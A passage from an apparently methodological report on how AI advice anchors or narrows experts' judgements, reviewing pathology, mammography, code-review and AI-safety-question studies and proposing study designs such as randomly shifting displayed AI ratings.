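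The choice between averaging and regression can matter more than clipping. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants on a university course made numerical forecasts and revised them after seeing advice. Regression gave one AI a weight of 0.65, while the average weight of advice was 0.38 with or without clipping. Regression gives more influence to cases where the advice is far from the first estimate. If a forecaster ignores advice 10 points away and moves 80% of the way to advice 30 points away, the average weight is 0.4 but the regression weight is 0.72. In the experiment, the same AI was the most influential of three advisers by regression and the least influential by averaging, although sampling error could explain either ranking.

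Researchers must also choose how to turn severity categories into numbers. If "low" to "critical" are numbered 1 to 4, the engineer who moved from "critical" to "medium" has a weight of 0.67. If each category instead stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, the weight is 0.99. Researchers should therefore settle the scale and the formula before they see the data. Vaccaro showed how much such choices matter by testing language models for anchoring in 2,430 defensible ways, which gave indices from below 0 to above 1.

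### What the pathology experiment found

Rosbach and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on experts' ratings. They asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. In each round, a 10-second countdown limited their time on half the images. The AI was a working detection model, highly accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the others.

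The AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA test. Here, switching towards the AI hurt more often than it helped. In 38 of the 560 aided readings (7%), an expert who was right at first followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who was wrong at first followed it to the correct side.

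In the regression, the experts' first estimates had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's estimates 0.44. The AI's coefficient was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. The normalised weight averaged 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as moderate anchoring that time pressure strengthened.

### Movement without any AI

Suppose an image contains 40% tumour cells. An expert estimates 50%, and then 38% two weeks later. If the AI's value is 40%, the weight of advice is (38 − 50) ÷ (40 − 50) = 1.2, even if the expert never saw that value and the second estimate just happened to be more accurate. Such retest noise affects all the figures from the pathology experiment.

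An expert who reads an image near the 25% threshold twice can place it on different sides without any outside influence. If the expert was right the first time and the AI was wrong, the switch counts as automation bias. The 7% may therefore include some switches that would have happened without the AI.

A worse problem is that the normalised weight can average about 0.5 without any anchoring. Suppose the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate have errors of the same typical size, and the expert's second reading is a fresh attempt made without reference to either. The second reading is then equally likely to be closer to the first estimate or to the AI's, so the normalised weight averages exactly 0.5. Under those conditions, an average of 0.51 would not require anchoring. Experts probably repeat some of their errors, which would bring the average without AI influence below 0.5, but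 nobody measured by how much.

Regression has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. If the AI is accurate, its estimate and the expert's second reading will both be high for images that show many tumour cells, so the estimate can help predict a reading that it never influenced.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the experts' and the AI's errors each have a standard deviation of 18 points. The figure of 18 is roughly in line with the experts' average unaided error of about 14 points. The result depends on how much of an expert's error recurs at the second reading.

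| Share of error variance that recurs | AI's coefficient if nobody sees the AI | True pull if the study finds 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All | 0 | 0.44 |

The first row fits the study poorly, because it implies a coefficient of 0.37 for the first estimate, well below the 0.55 the researchers found. So some of the 0.44 is probably real movement towards the AI's ratings, but the study can't show how much.

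Time pressure makes the comparison between 0.41 and 0.48 harder to interpret, because the experts made larger unaided errors with the countdown, and noisier readings can raise the AI's coefficient even if the AI's influence hasn't changed. The study found a statistically significant rise in the normalised weight, from 0.48 to 0.54, but retest noise can raise that measure too.

More experienced experts appeared to rely less on the AI. Their normalised weight fell by 0.06 for each step up in experience, from under 5 years to over 15. They may resist the AI better, or they may give more consistent estimates when they look at an image twice.

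### How far the study deals with these problems

Rosbach and colleagues always held the unaided round first, and no group read the images twice without AI. Their regression includes an effect for each participant but not for each image, and it omits the true percentage. They also used only 20 images, each with a single AI value, so the 560 readings contain much less information about the AI's influence than 560 independent readings would.

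The researchers checked whether the AI's coefficient depended on the quality of its advice. It was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when the AI was further away. They take the second figure as evidence that experts couldn't fully disregard poor advice. But a similar split can arise even if nobody sees the AI's output. The cases where the AI was closer tend to be those where the expert's first estimate was relatively poor, and a fresh reading will tend to improve on a poor estimate. In the invented example, if there were no recurring errors and experts didn't see the AI's output, the two coefficients would be about 0.7 and 0.2.

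The researchers published the participants' responses and a table describing each image, so the analysis could be improved by adding the true percentage to the regression. This would remove the part of the AI's coefficient that arises only because the experts' and the AI's estimates both follow the truth. It would not remove the part that comes from errors they share, such as mistaking the same inflamed cells for a tumour.

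Besides the AI's number, the aided experts saw highlights on the cells it had detected and examples to explain its reasoning. They might therefore have noticed cells they had overlooked and changed their estimates for a good reason.

### Adding a second reading without AI

The simplest remedy is to have experts make some of their second readings without AI. A study would proceed as follows:

1. Every expert rates every item unaided.
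2. After a gap, the researchers choose at random which items each expert will see with the AI's rating and which without it.
3. The researchers apply the same formula to both sets, using the AI's rating even where the expert didn't see it.
4. The difference between the two results shows the effect of seeing the AI's rating.

For overturned answers, the last step is a subtraction. If 7% of the aided readings changed from right to wrong in the AI's direction, and 4% of the unaided ones did too, the AI accounts for 3 percentage points. For a regression coefficient, the calculation is:

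pull = (coefficient with AI − coefficient without AI) ÷ (1 − coefficient without AI)

With coefficients of 0.44 and 0.20, the pull is (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.30. This assumes that an aided expert's reading is a weighted average of the AI's value and the reading they would have made without it.

Giving each expert both aided and unaided items keeps differences between experts from distorting the comparison, but experience with the AI could still change how an expert approaches the unaided items. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that researchers can underestimate an intervention's effect because of how they assign cases to decision makers. A study could guard against this by also including some experts who do all their second readings without AI.

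### Shifting the AI's rating at random

A second unaided reading does not remove the correlation between the AI's value and the truth. Researchers can break that link by adding a random amount to the value before they show it. This shift is unrelated to the item, the expert's first estimate and any chance error in the second reading, so if final ratings follow it, the displayed number must have caused the movement.

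Suppose experts' first estimates average 50% for the image that contains 40% tumour cells. If they read it again without AI, their estimates would average 44%. The AI's value is 40%, and its true pull is 0.3. The researchers show some experts 30%, others 40% and the rest 50%.

| AI value shown | How the final average arises | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 30 | 39.8% |
| 40% | 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 40 | 42.8% |
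| 50% | 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 50 | 45.8% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the displayed value rises by 20 points and the final average by 6, so the pull is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. This is Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index, except that it uses averages instead of medians and the experts believe the anchors came from the AI. For the experts who saw the AI's real value, the averages give a weight of advice of (42.8 − 50) ÷ (40 − 50) = 0.72, which is more than twice the true pull.

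In a full study, the researchers would:

1. choose a range of shifts that keeps the displayed values believable, such as 10 points up or down;
2. draw a new shift for each combination of expert and item;
3. record the final rating, and what the expert would do as a result;
4. regress the final rating on the shift, with expert and item effects;
5. tell participants afterwards that they saw altered values.

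Differences between items no longer distort the result, because different experts see different AI ratings for the same item. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) compares recommendations to instrumental variables, which economists use to isolate cause and effect when they can't directly control people's choices. Randomly shifting the AI's rating plays a similar role.

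Larger shifts give more precise results, but experts may respond to them differently. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes evidence that people give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. Using several sizes of shift would show whether this happens. On a scale from 0 to 100, researchers also need to avoid items where the AI's value is too close to one end to shift equally in both directions.

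The method needs many readings. If final ratings vary by about 15 points for other reasons, 560 readings with shifts of 10 points up or down would be enough to estimate the pull to within about 0.12, and so to tell a pull of 0.3 from none. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between 0.41 and 0.48 would take roughly 14,000 readings, or about 3,600 with shifts of 20 points.

If engineers rate severity in categories, the researchers could randomly move the AI's rating one category up or down and compare how many engineers choose each category. Whether the ratings are categories or percentages, the researchers have to compare the shift towards the AI's rating with a Bayesian benchmark before calling it a bias.

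### Can an expert's own first rating be an anchor?

Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, but writing one down may itself affect the expert. An expert who has written "critical" may be reluctant to change it, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it is in AI-first review.

In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial on this kind of anchoring, without AI. They asked 108 computer science researchers to review a fake paper. Half saw an animated chart in which the paper's method improved a score by 0.4 points. For the other half, the animation appeared stuck on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After these reviewers submitted their review scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and invited them to revise. If their first scores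 acted as anchors, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the reviewers who saw the full result from the start.

| | First score | Revised score | Score from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the paper's conclusions (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The trial found no significant evidence of anchoring. A random reviewer who saw the full result from the start had a 50% chance of giving a higher overall score than a random reviewer from the other group (p = 0.61).

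The result for the evidence score is fairly convincing, because the reviewers closed the whole gap. The overall score is much less informative, because the gap was only about half a point to begin with and individual scores varied more than the researchers had expected. The reported variances give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.7 points for the remaining difference, which is compatible both with no anchoring and with reviewers not adjusting at all. Among the 26 least confident reviewers, those who revised their scores ended up lower than those who had seen the full result from the start, but the group is too small for this to be conclusive.

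The reviewers in the trial could also change their first score easily, because they could blame it on a broken chart, but an engineer who changes a severity rating may have to admit to overlooking something. Liu and colleagues note that reviewers might defend their scores more strongly if their peers can see them.

Evidence on whether other people's scores influence reviewers is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of fictitious reviewers. They also cite a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference that found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

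Researchers could use random shifts to test how giving a first rating changes the effect of an AI's advice. Because the method doesn't need a first estimate, they could randomly assign some engineers to rate each hazard before seeing the shifted value and others to see it immediately. If the shifted value moved ratings less in the group that rated first, that would show that recording a judgement makes experts hold on to it. Comparing both groups' ratings with the verified answers would show whether this made them more accurate.

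## Do experts find less where the AI is silent or wrong?

To test whether AI output makes experts overlook things, researchers need problems they know the AI missed, because ratings can't show this effect. Breast screening is a good source because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer.

### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, to interpret 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI, which marked areas it scored 10 or higher out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had deliberately picked many cases on which the AI failed, so it missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

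The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. The detection ratio r is therefore about 0.55.

The AI marked 26 of the 40 cancers, or 65%. A reader who finds 4.5 fewer of the 14 cancers the AI missed has to find 4.5 more of the 26 it marked to find as many cancers overall as without it. That means finding 17 percentage points more of the marked cancers, which is impossible for readers who already find more than 83% of them unaided. In ordinary screening the total loss would probably be smaller, because an AI that doctors use should miss a smaller share of cancers.

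### Readers also raised fewer false alarms

On the 14 mammograms that the AI marked wrongly, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. It should have fallen if they had simply followed the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a false positive on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. A score as low as 35 may have reassured them that the area was not suspicious.

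But the readers may also have become less willing to recall patients by the second round, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the study can't separate such a change from the effect of the AI.

The false alarms give a rough idea of how much this could matter. On the wrongly marked mammograms, the recall rate fell from 79% to 61%, which lowers the odds of a recall from 3.8 to 1.6. If the readers' odds of recalling a missed cancer fell by the same proportion for reasons unrelated to the AI, detection would have dropped from 71% to about 51% without the AI. The AI would then account only for the fall from 51% to 39%, and r would be 0.76 instead of 0.55.

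This probably understates the AI's harm, since its low scores may well have caused much of the drop in recalls. Readers might also have remembered some of the cancers from the first round, which would make the AI's effect look smaller than it was.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) has the same difficulty. Its six radiologists missed more on chest X-rays that a sham AI had wrongly cleared than they did unaided, but the unaided session always came first, and only four X-rays tested this kind of error.

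### Older software, separate groups

Giving the two conditions to different people keeps the order of the conditions from affecting the results. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) did this in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. They studied computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Their 60 cases included 30 cancers, and the software had missed 20 of those cancers. To keep readers from noticing how often the software failed, they included about as many correctly marked cancers as in an earlier trial that the readers knew.

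The 20 readers who used the software found an average of only 52% of the cancers. This surprised the researchers, who wondered whether the cancers were very hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to review the same cases without the software. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Differences in qualifications probably don't explain the gap, though. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers, so the aided group should if anything have done better. The aided readers were also told to look at the films before the computer's marks. If they did, looking first without recording their findings wasn't enough to keep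 the marks from affecting their search.

Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers each worked with and without the software in random order. On average, the software made no significant difference. But among the six best readers, sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower with the software (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), so each found about two fewer. The other 44 readers gained 1.6 points on the 45 easier cancers, or less than one cancer each.

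The robot arithmetic predicts this for strong reviewers, but the evidence is exploratory. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "best" and "hardest" after looking at the data, and people picked for high unaided scores tend to score a little lower the next time, whatever the condition. Laboratory experiments summarised in *The message matters* also support this. People missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

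### Where the readers looked

If readers find less because they search less, their eye movements should change. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the change was small. On the cancers that the AI missed, fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one spot, fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or from about 12 to 11 over a 25-second reading.

Even if detection had fallen in exact proportion to fixations, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to 66%, not to 39%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the *Radiology* article as describing reduced search effort "leading to undetected lesions". A 6% drop in the fixation rate is weak support for that causal claim.

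News reports have made the gaze evidence look stronger than it is. The average fixation also became slightly shorter with the AI, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this change for the cancers that the AI missed. So does Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, which concludes that "The visual search itself contracted." However, Taib and colleagues' abstract reports the shorter fixations for the cases with false alarms, and the passage quoted by Hall likewise describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. The shorter fixations therefore occurred in the cases where readers' decisions improved. For the missed cancers, the only reported change was the small fall in the fixation rate.

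The fixation rate is also a crude measure. The fixations last about half a second each and fill only about a quarter of the reading time, so the count probably leaves out many shorter pauses. More importantly, an average over the whole image doesn't show whether the reader ever looked at the cancer.

Researchers who study visual search divide misses into three kinds. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they pass over it too quickly to recognize it. In a decision error, the person looks at it for long enough but dismisses it. Decision errors could explain how detection fell so far while gaze hardly changed. A reader might notice a faint shadow, see that the AI hadn't marked it and dismiss it. In the robot example, the engineer would think of the misunderstood speech and then leave it out. To test this, researchers would have to compare how long readers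 looked at each missed cancer in the two rounds.

### Looking at less and finding more

Experts can look at a smaller area without doing a worse review. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
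| Share of the breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Overall accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The radiologists covered 14% less area, yet their overall accuracy improved. Sensitivity and specificity both rose, but neither change was statistically significant on its own.

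The quality of the AI probably explains why. According to an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it, so concentrating on the areas it marked was a sensible strategy. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) says that low scores seemed to help radiologists move quickly through normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. The same habits would be dangerous when a cancer is in an unmarked part of the breast. An average over all cases mostly reflects the ones the AI got right, so it can't show how large that danger is.

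AI output can also lead readers to look at more of the image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw boxes around suspicious areas covered more of the lungs and took longer, but reached the suspicious area sooner. A gaze result from one display may therefore not apply to another.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI label alone changes where people look. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code but were told that an AI had generated certain parts. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer than others looked at the same code without a label. On one 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer. The length of their eye movements, which the study used as a sign of how closely people read, didn't change.

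Many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements suggested only that they had spent longer on it. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but chose not to score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. In a hazard review with a fixed deadline, extra time on the rows with an AI label would leave less time for other work, perhaps the search for missing rows.

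### Developers who started from GPT-4's review

Code review resembles hazard analysis more than mammography does, because a program can go wrong in many ways. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to errors in logic. Twenty-nine developers produced 72 reviews, a third without AI and a third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue and told the developers that an AI had written it.

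GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. Most of that 50% was already in GPT-4's reviews, so the developers who started from them seem to have added very little. GPT-4 missed, for example, a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

With two assumptions, these figures give a rough value for r. GPT-4 missed 58% of the planted issues. If the developers kept every planted issue on its list, they found another 8% of the planted issues themselves, which is 14% of those it missed. If developers working alone would have found half of those missed issues, r is 0.14 ÷ 0.50, or 0.28.

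The assumption that developers kept every correct issue GPT-4 listed is fairly safe, because they usually reported every planted issue when they received the complete list. On average, they kept 89% of all GPT-4's comments. If they had kept only that share of the correct ones, r would be 0.43. The assumption about developers working alone is less certain, because the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. If unaided developers would have found only 35% of those issues, r would be about 0.39.

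The other issues in the reviews suggest a milder effect. Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, of which they kept 7.1 from GPT-4 and added 4.7 themselves. Developers working alone reported an average of 7.7, some of which GPT-4 would also have listed, so r across all kinds of issue is at least 4.7 ÷ 7.7, or 0.61.

Developers with the complete list of planted issues reported 9.6 issues, 4.0 from the list and 5.6 of their own. Those working alone found about two planted issues and 5.7 others. By this count, the complete list didn't narrow the developers' search. That list was less than half as long as GPT-4's, so the length of an AI's list may matter, which would be easy to test. The comparison is rough, though, and many of the issues not on the list were minor. Two independent developers rated the planted issues as more serious on average than the others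 that people or GPT-4 reported.

### Fewer lines between them

Tufano and colleagues also found that developers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 distinct lines of code between them, compared with 484 for those without AI. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in both groups. The total was lower with GPT-4 because developers who saw its review tended to comment on the same lines as each other.

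This matters for safety teams, which rely on different people noticing different things. If the developers had made all their usual comments and added GPT-4's, the total could have fallen only through chance differences between the people in each group. So the developers must have skipped some lines they would otherwise have commented on.

However, a single comment can apply to a whole function, so a few broad comments could account for much of the 113-line gap. This kind of coverage also records only what people wrote about, so a developer who studied a line and found no fault leaves the same record as one who never looked at it. Similarly, counting the subsystems or kinds of hazard in a hazard table shows how widely the finished analysis ranges, but not how widely the engineers searched.

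### What time logs leave out

A company can log reading time more easily than it can track eye movements, but total time is a poor indicator of whether experts found more or less. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read much faster with AI and their sensitivity fell. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors looking for bulges in brain arteries also read faster with AI, but their sensitivity rose.

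| Task | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Detection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | 21 s | 13 s | Sensitivity fell by 7% |
| Brain aneurysms | 179 s | 136 s | Sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% |
| Code review (Tufano and colleagues) | 42 min | 56 min | No change in the median share of planted issues |

The code reviews with AI took longer on average, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. So a shortened schedule can't explain the low r in that experiment.

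A log is more useful if it separates time spent checking the AI's entries from time spent looking elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues came close to this by recording activity in the developers' editing software. Developers with the complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, and those working alone spent 12. But checking a comment also means reading the code it refers to, and the log doesn't distinguish that reading from an independent search.

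Once researchers have shown that experts find less, data on gaze, coverage and time can help explain why. These data can't replace a count of the problems that the AI missed and the expert found.

### When the AI gives a wrong answer

An AI's wrong answers can lead people to make errors of commission as well as omission. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up when checking AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The 416 participants were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and were not experts in the subjects. For each question, the researchers combined three people's answers into one group answer.

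Some participants saw three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, with a reason for each. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| | Alone | With Sonnet's answers | Alone | With Gemini's parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

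The two columns for people working alone differ in the first row because Sonnet and Gemini got different questions wrong. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. The small changes in overall accuracy are therefore the net result of large gains and losses, as in Skitka's flight simulator study.

In one set of questions, participants missed 10% of the unsafe plans when working alone, 19% with Sonnet and 15% with Gemini. Offering alternative answers didn't reliably help either. In a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, participants who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden Sonnet's ranking, so participants weren't just picking the first answer. The wrong answer that Sonnet ranked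 highest may have seemed persuasive to them too.

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of participants may explain part of the change. They also used the answer a model gave on its own to judge whether it was "wrong", and that answer wasn't always the advice participants saw.

### Four rough detection ratios

These experiments give four estimates of r, shown here with each experiment's own break-even value.

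| Experiment | Calculation | r | Break-even r | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 39 ÷ 71 | 0.55 | Above 0.55 if readers alone find over 83% of the marked cancers | Only the AI changed between rounds |
| Tufano and colleagues, code | (8 ÷ 58) ÷ 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | Developers kept all the planted issues GPT-4 listed, and the ones it missed were no harder |
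| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 20.6 ÷ 36.7 | 0.56 | 0.63 | The groups were alike, and the advice was wrong whenever the model was |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | 21.8 ÷ 36.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | The same as for Sonnet |

The four values measure somewhat different things, so averaging them would make little sense. Taib and colleagues' figure is a ratio of medians for experienced readers, while Shi and colleagues' figures are for groups of three non-experts and include wrong answers as well as omissions.

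All four values of r are below the robot's break-even value of 0.67, but AI output didn't necessarily do harm in all four cases. The developers had the lowest r, yet they lost nothing overall, because they found only half of the issues alone and so had plenty to gain from a list that contained 42% of them. Their r equals their own break-even value because the medians with and without AI were the same. Even that result is imprecise, since Tufano and colleagues' statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue.

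Shi and colleagues' two values are almost the same, but people did slightly worse overall with Sonnet's help and better with Gemini's. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. Its help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points on those questions and lowered it by 16.1 points on the rest, which added 0.653 × 7.3 = 4.8 points to overall accuracy and took away 0.347 × 16.1 = 5.6. Gemini alone was right on 63.4%, and its help added 7.3 points to overall accuracy and took away 5.3.

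With these values of r, the engineer would find between 14.7 and 16.6 of the robot's hazards, compared with 17 unaided. That is a smaller loss than in Siddique's example, where the number falls to 13.6. Part of the difference is that the AI didn't shorten anyone's schedule in these experiments. Without the time parameter, Siddique's r would rise from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still lower than any of the four estimates. If the adjusted figure of 0.76 for the mammogram readers were correct and applied to the robot, the engineer would find 17.6 hazards, slightly more than unaided.

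The estimate of 0.28 would be the easiest to improve. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, including GPT-4's reviews, so other researchers could identify the planted issues that GPT-4 missed in each program and count how many developers found them with and without its review. This count would replace both assumptions.

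## Can framing, attention and self-doubt be measured separately?

The developers who started from GPT-4's code review found very few of the planted issues it had missed, but the experiment doesn't show why. They may never have thought of those issues, used up their effort checking GPT-4's comments, or noticed problems and left them out. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they submit their own, but that might do little about problems reviewers notice and leave out. To choose a remedy, a company needs to know how much each cause contributes.

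### Why final reports can't separate the losses

In Siddique's formula, the share of AI-missed hazards that engineers report is a single product:

share reported = framing × attention × retention × time × human skill

A study that scores final reports gets one number for the left side and has five unknowns on the right. Very different values can fit that number equally well:

| | Framing | Attention | Retention | Time |
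|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique's values | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Mostly a narrowed search | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mostly self-doubt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.8 |

The four values in each row multiply to 0.1008. With human skill at 0.85, every row predicts that engineers will report 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed, which gives Siddique's overall quality of 0.68. But the rows describe very different reviews. In the second row, engineers can think of only 28% of the relevant kinds of problem. In the third, they can think of all of them but drop 86% of what they find. Withholding the AI's list until after the search would help greatly in the second row and hardly at all in the third.

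Collecting more reports would only make the estimate of the product more precise. With an unaided group, researchers could measure human skill and so work out r, but r is still the product of four unknowns. To separate them, researchers have to record what engineers do before writing the report, change one condition at a time, or preferably both.

### Something to record for each parameter

Each parameter can have its own measurement:

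| Parameter | What researchers record | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Kinds of hazard missing from the AI's list that engineers name in a fixed period, with nothing to check | Average with the list ÷ average without it |
| Attention | Logged share of the session that engineers spend beyond the AI's items | Share with the list ÷ share without it |
| Retention | Share of privately noted hazards, missing from the AI's list, that reach the report | Share with the list ÷ share without it |
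| Time | Time the experimenter allows | Time allowed with AI ÷ original time |

The fixed period isolates framing because everyone has the same time, nobody has AI entries to check and the notes stay private. It should be a separate short task, because building it into the review itself would guarantee engineers some time to search, which would change their attention.

A comparison of how many kinds of hazard engineers find should leave out the kinds on the AI's list, because engineers who have read the list have no reason to repeat them. Suppose unaided engineers name eight kinds in 30 minutes, three of which are on the list, and engineers who have read the list name four other kinds. Leaving out the AI's kinds for both groups gives four against five, or a framing parameter of 0.8. Comparing four with eight would make it look as if half the search had disappeared. *Exposure effects in design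 idea generation*, a paper on engineering design, describes a rival explanation of why examples seem to limit people's ideas, which is that the examples may use up part of the pool of possible solutions before the search begins.

That correction can introduce the opposite error, because the unaided engineers spent some of their 30 minutes on the three kinds they shared with the AI. Researchers could also measure how quickly people run out of new kinds. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how many new categories each person adds over ten ideas, with up to three new categories per idea, one for each dimension. For hazards, the dimensions might be the part of the robot involved, how it goes wrong and who gets hurt. An engineer stuck in the AI's way of thinking would keep listing hazards but add few new categories.

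A framing parameter of 0.8 for kinds of hazard doesn't mean that engineers can reach 80% of the hazards, because the missing kinds might contain one hazard each or most of the serious ones. Researchers therefore need to report which kinds disappeared as well as how many.

A study could test the value Siddique assumes for attention by giving engineers one window for checking the AI's entries and another for searching for other hazards, then checking a sample of the window logs against screen recordings. Researchers should divide unaided engineers' time in the same way, because those engineers also spend some of it on hazards the AI would have listed.

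Retention is the easiest parameter to separate, because complete notes split r into a search part and a reporting part without any assumption about how people think. Suppose that, of the real hazards they noted and the AI missed, engineers with the AI's list report 60% and unaided engineers report 90%. The retention parameter is then 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67.

The notes have to be private. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ideas that never come to mind from ideas that people hold back because they expect others to judge them. If engineers think a manager will read their notes, they may leave hazards they are unsure about out of both the notes and the report, and researchers would mistake self-doubt for a narrowed search. Note-taking could also make engineers more willing to report a finding. Comparing final reports from sessions with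 and without notes would show whether it does.

The experimenter sets the time parameter, so it needs no estimate. The study has to measure how much detection falls when the schedule is shorter.

### Fault trees with missing branches

No study has measured the framing parameter for AI hazard lists, but psychologists have long studied what people fail to notice when someone else sets out a problem. The closest work to safety engineering used fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people trees for a car that fails to start. The trees had four to eight branches, such as "battery charge insufficient", and one for "all other problems".

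If a fault tree leaves out the fuel system, people should assign a larger share of failures to "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that both students and experienced garage mechanics were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but still didn't adjust fully.

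These results concern people's estimates of how much a tree leaves out. An engineer could badly underestimate that and still find the missing hazards when told to search. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, came closer to measuring the search. They tested three explanations for the underestimation: people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or assume that a credible tree would include everything important. They isolated the first by having people generate causes as a separate task, much like the fixed exploration period. They found that failure to think of causes was a broad problem and that uncertainty about categories sometimes added to it, but that credibility had no effect.

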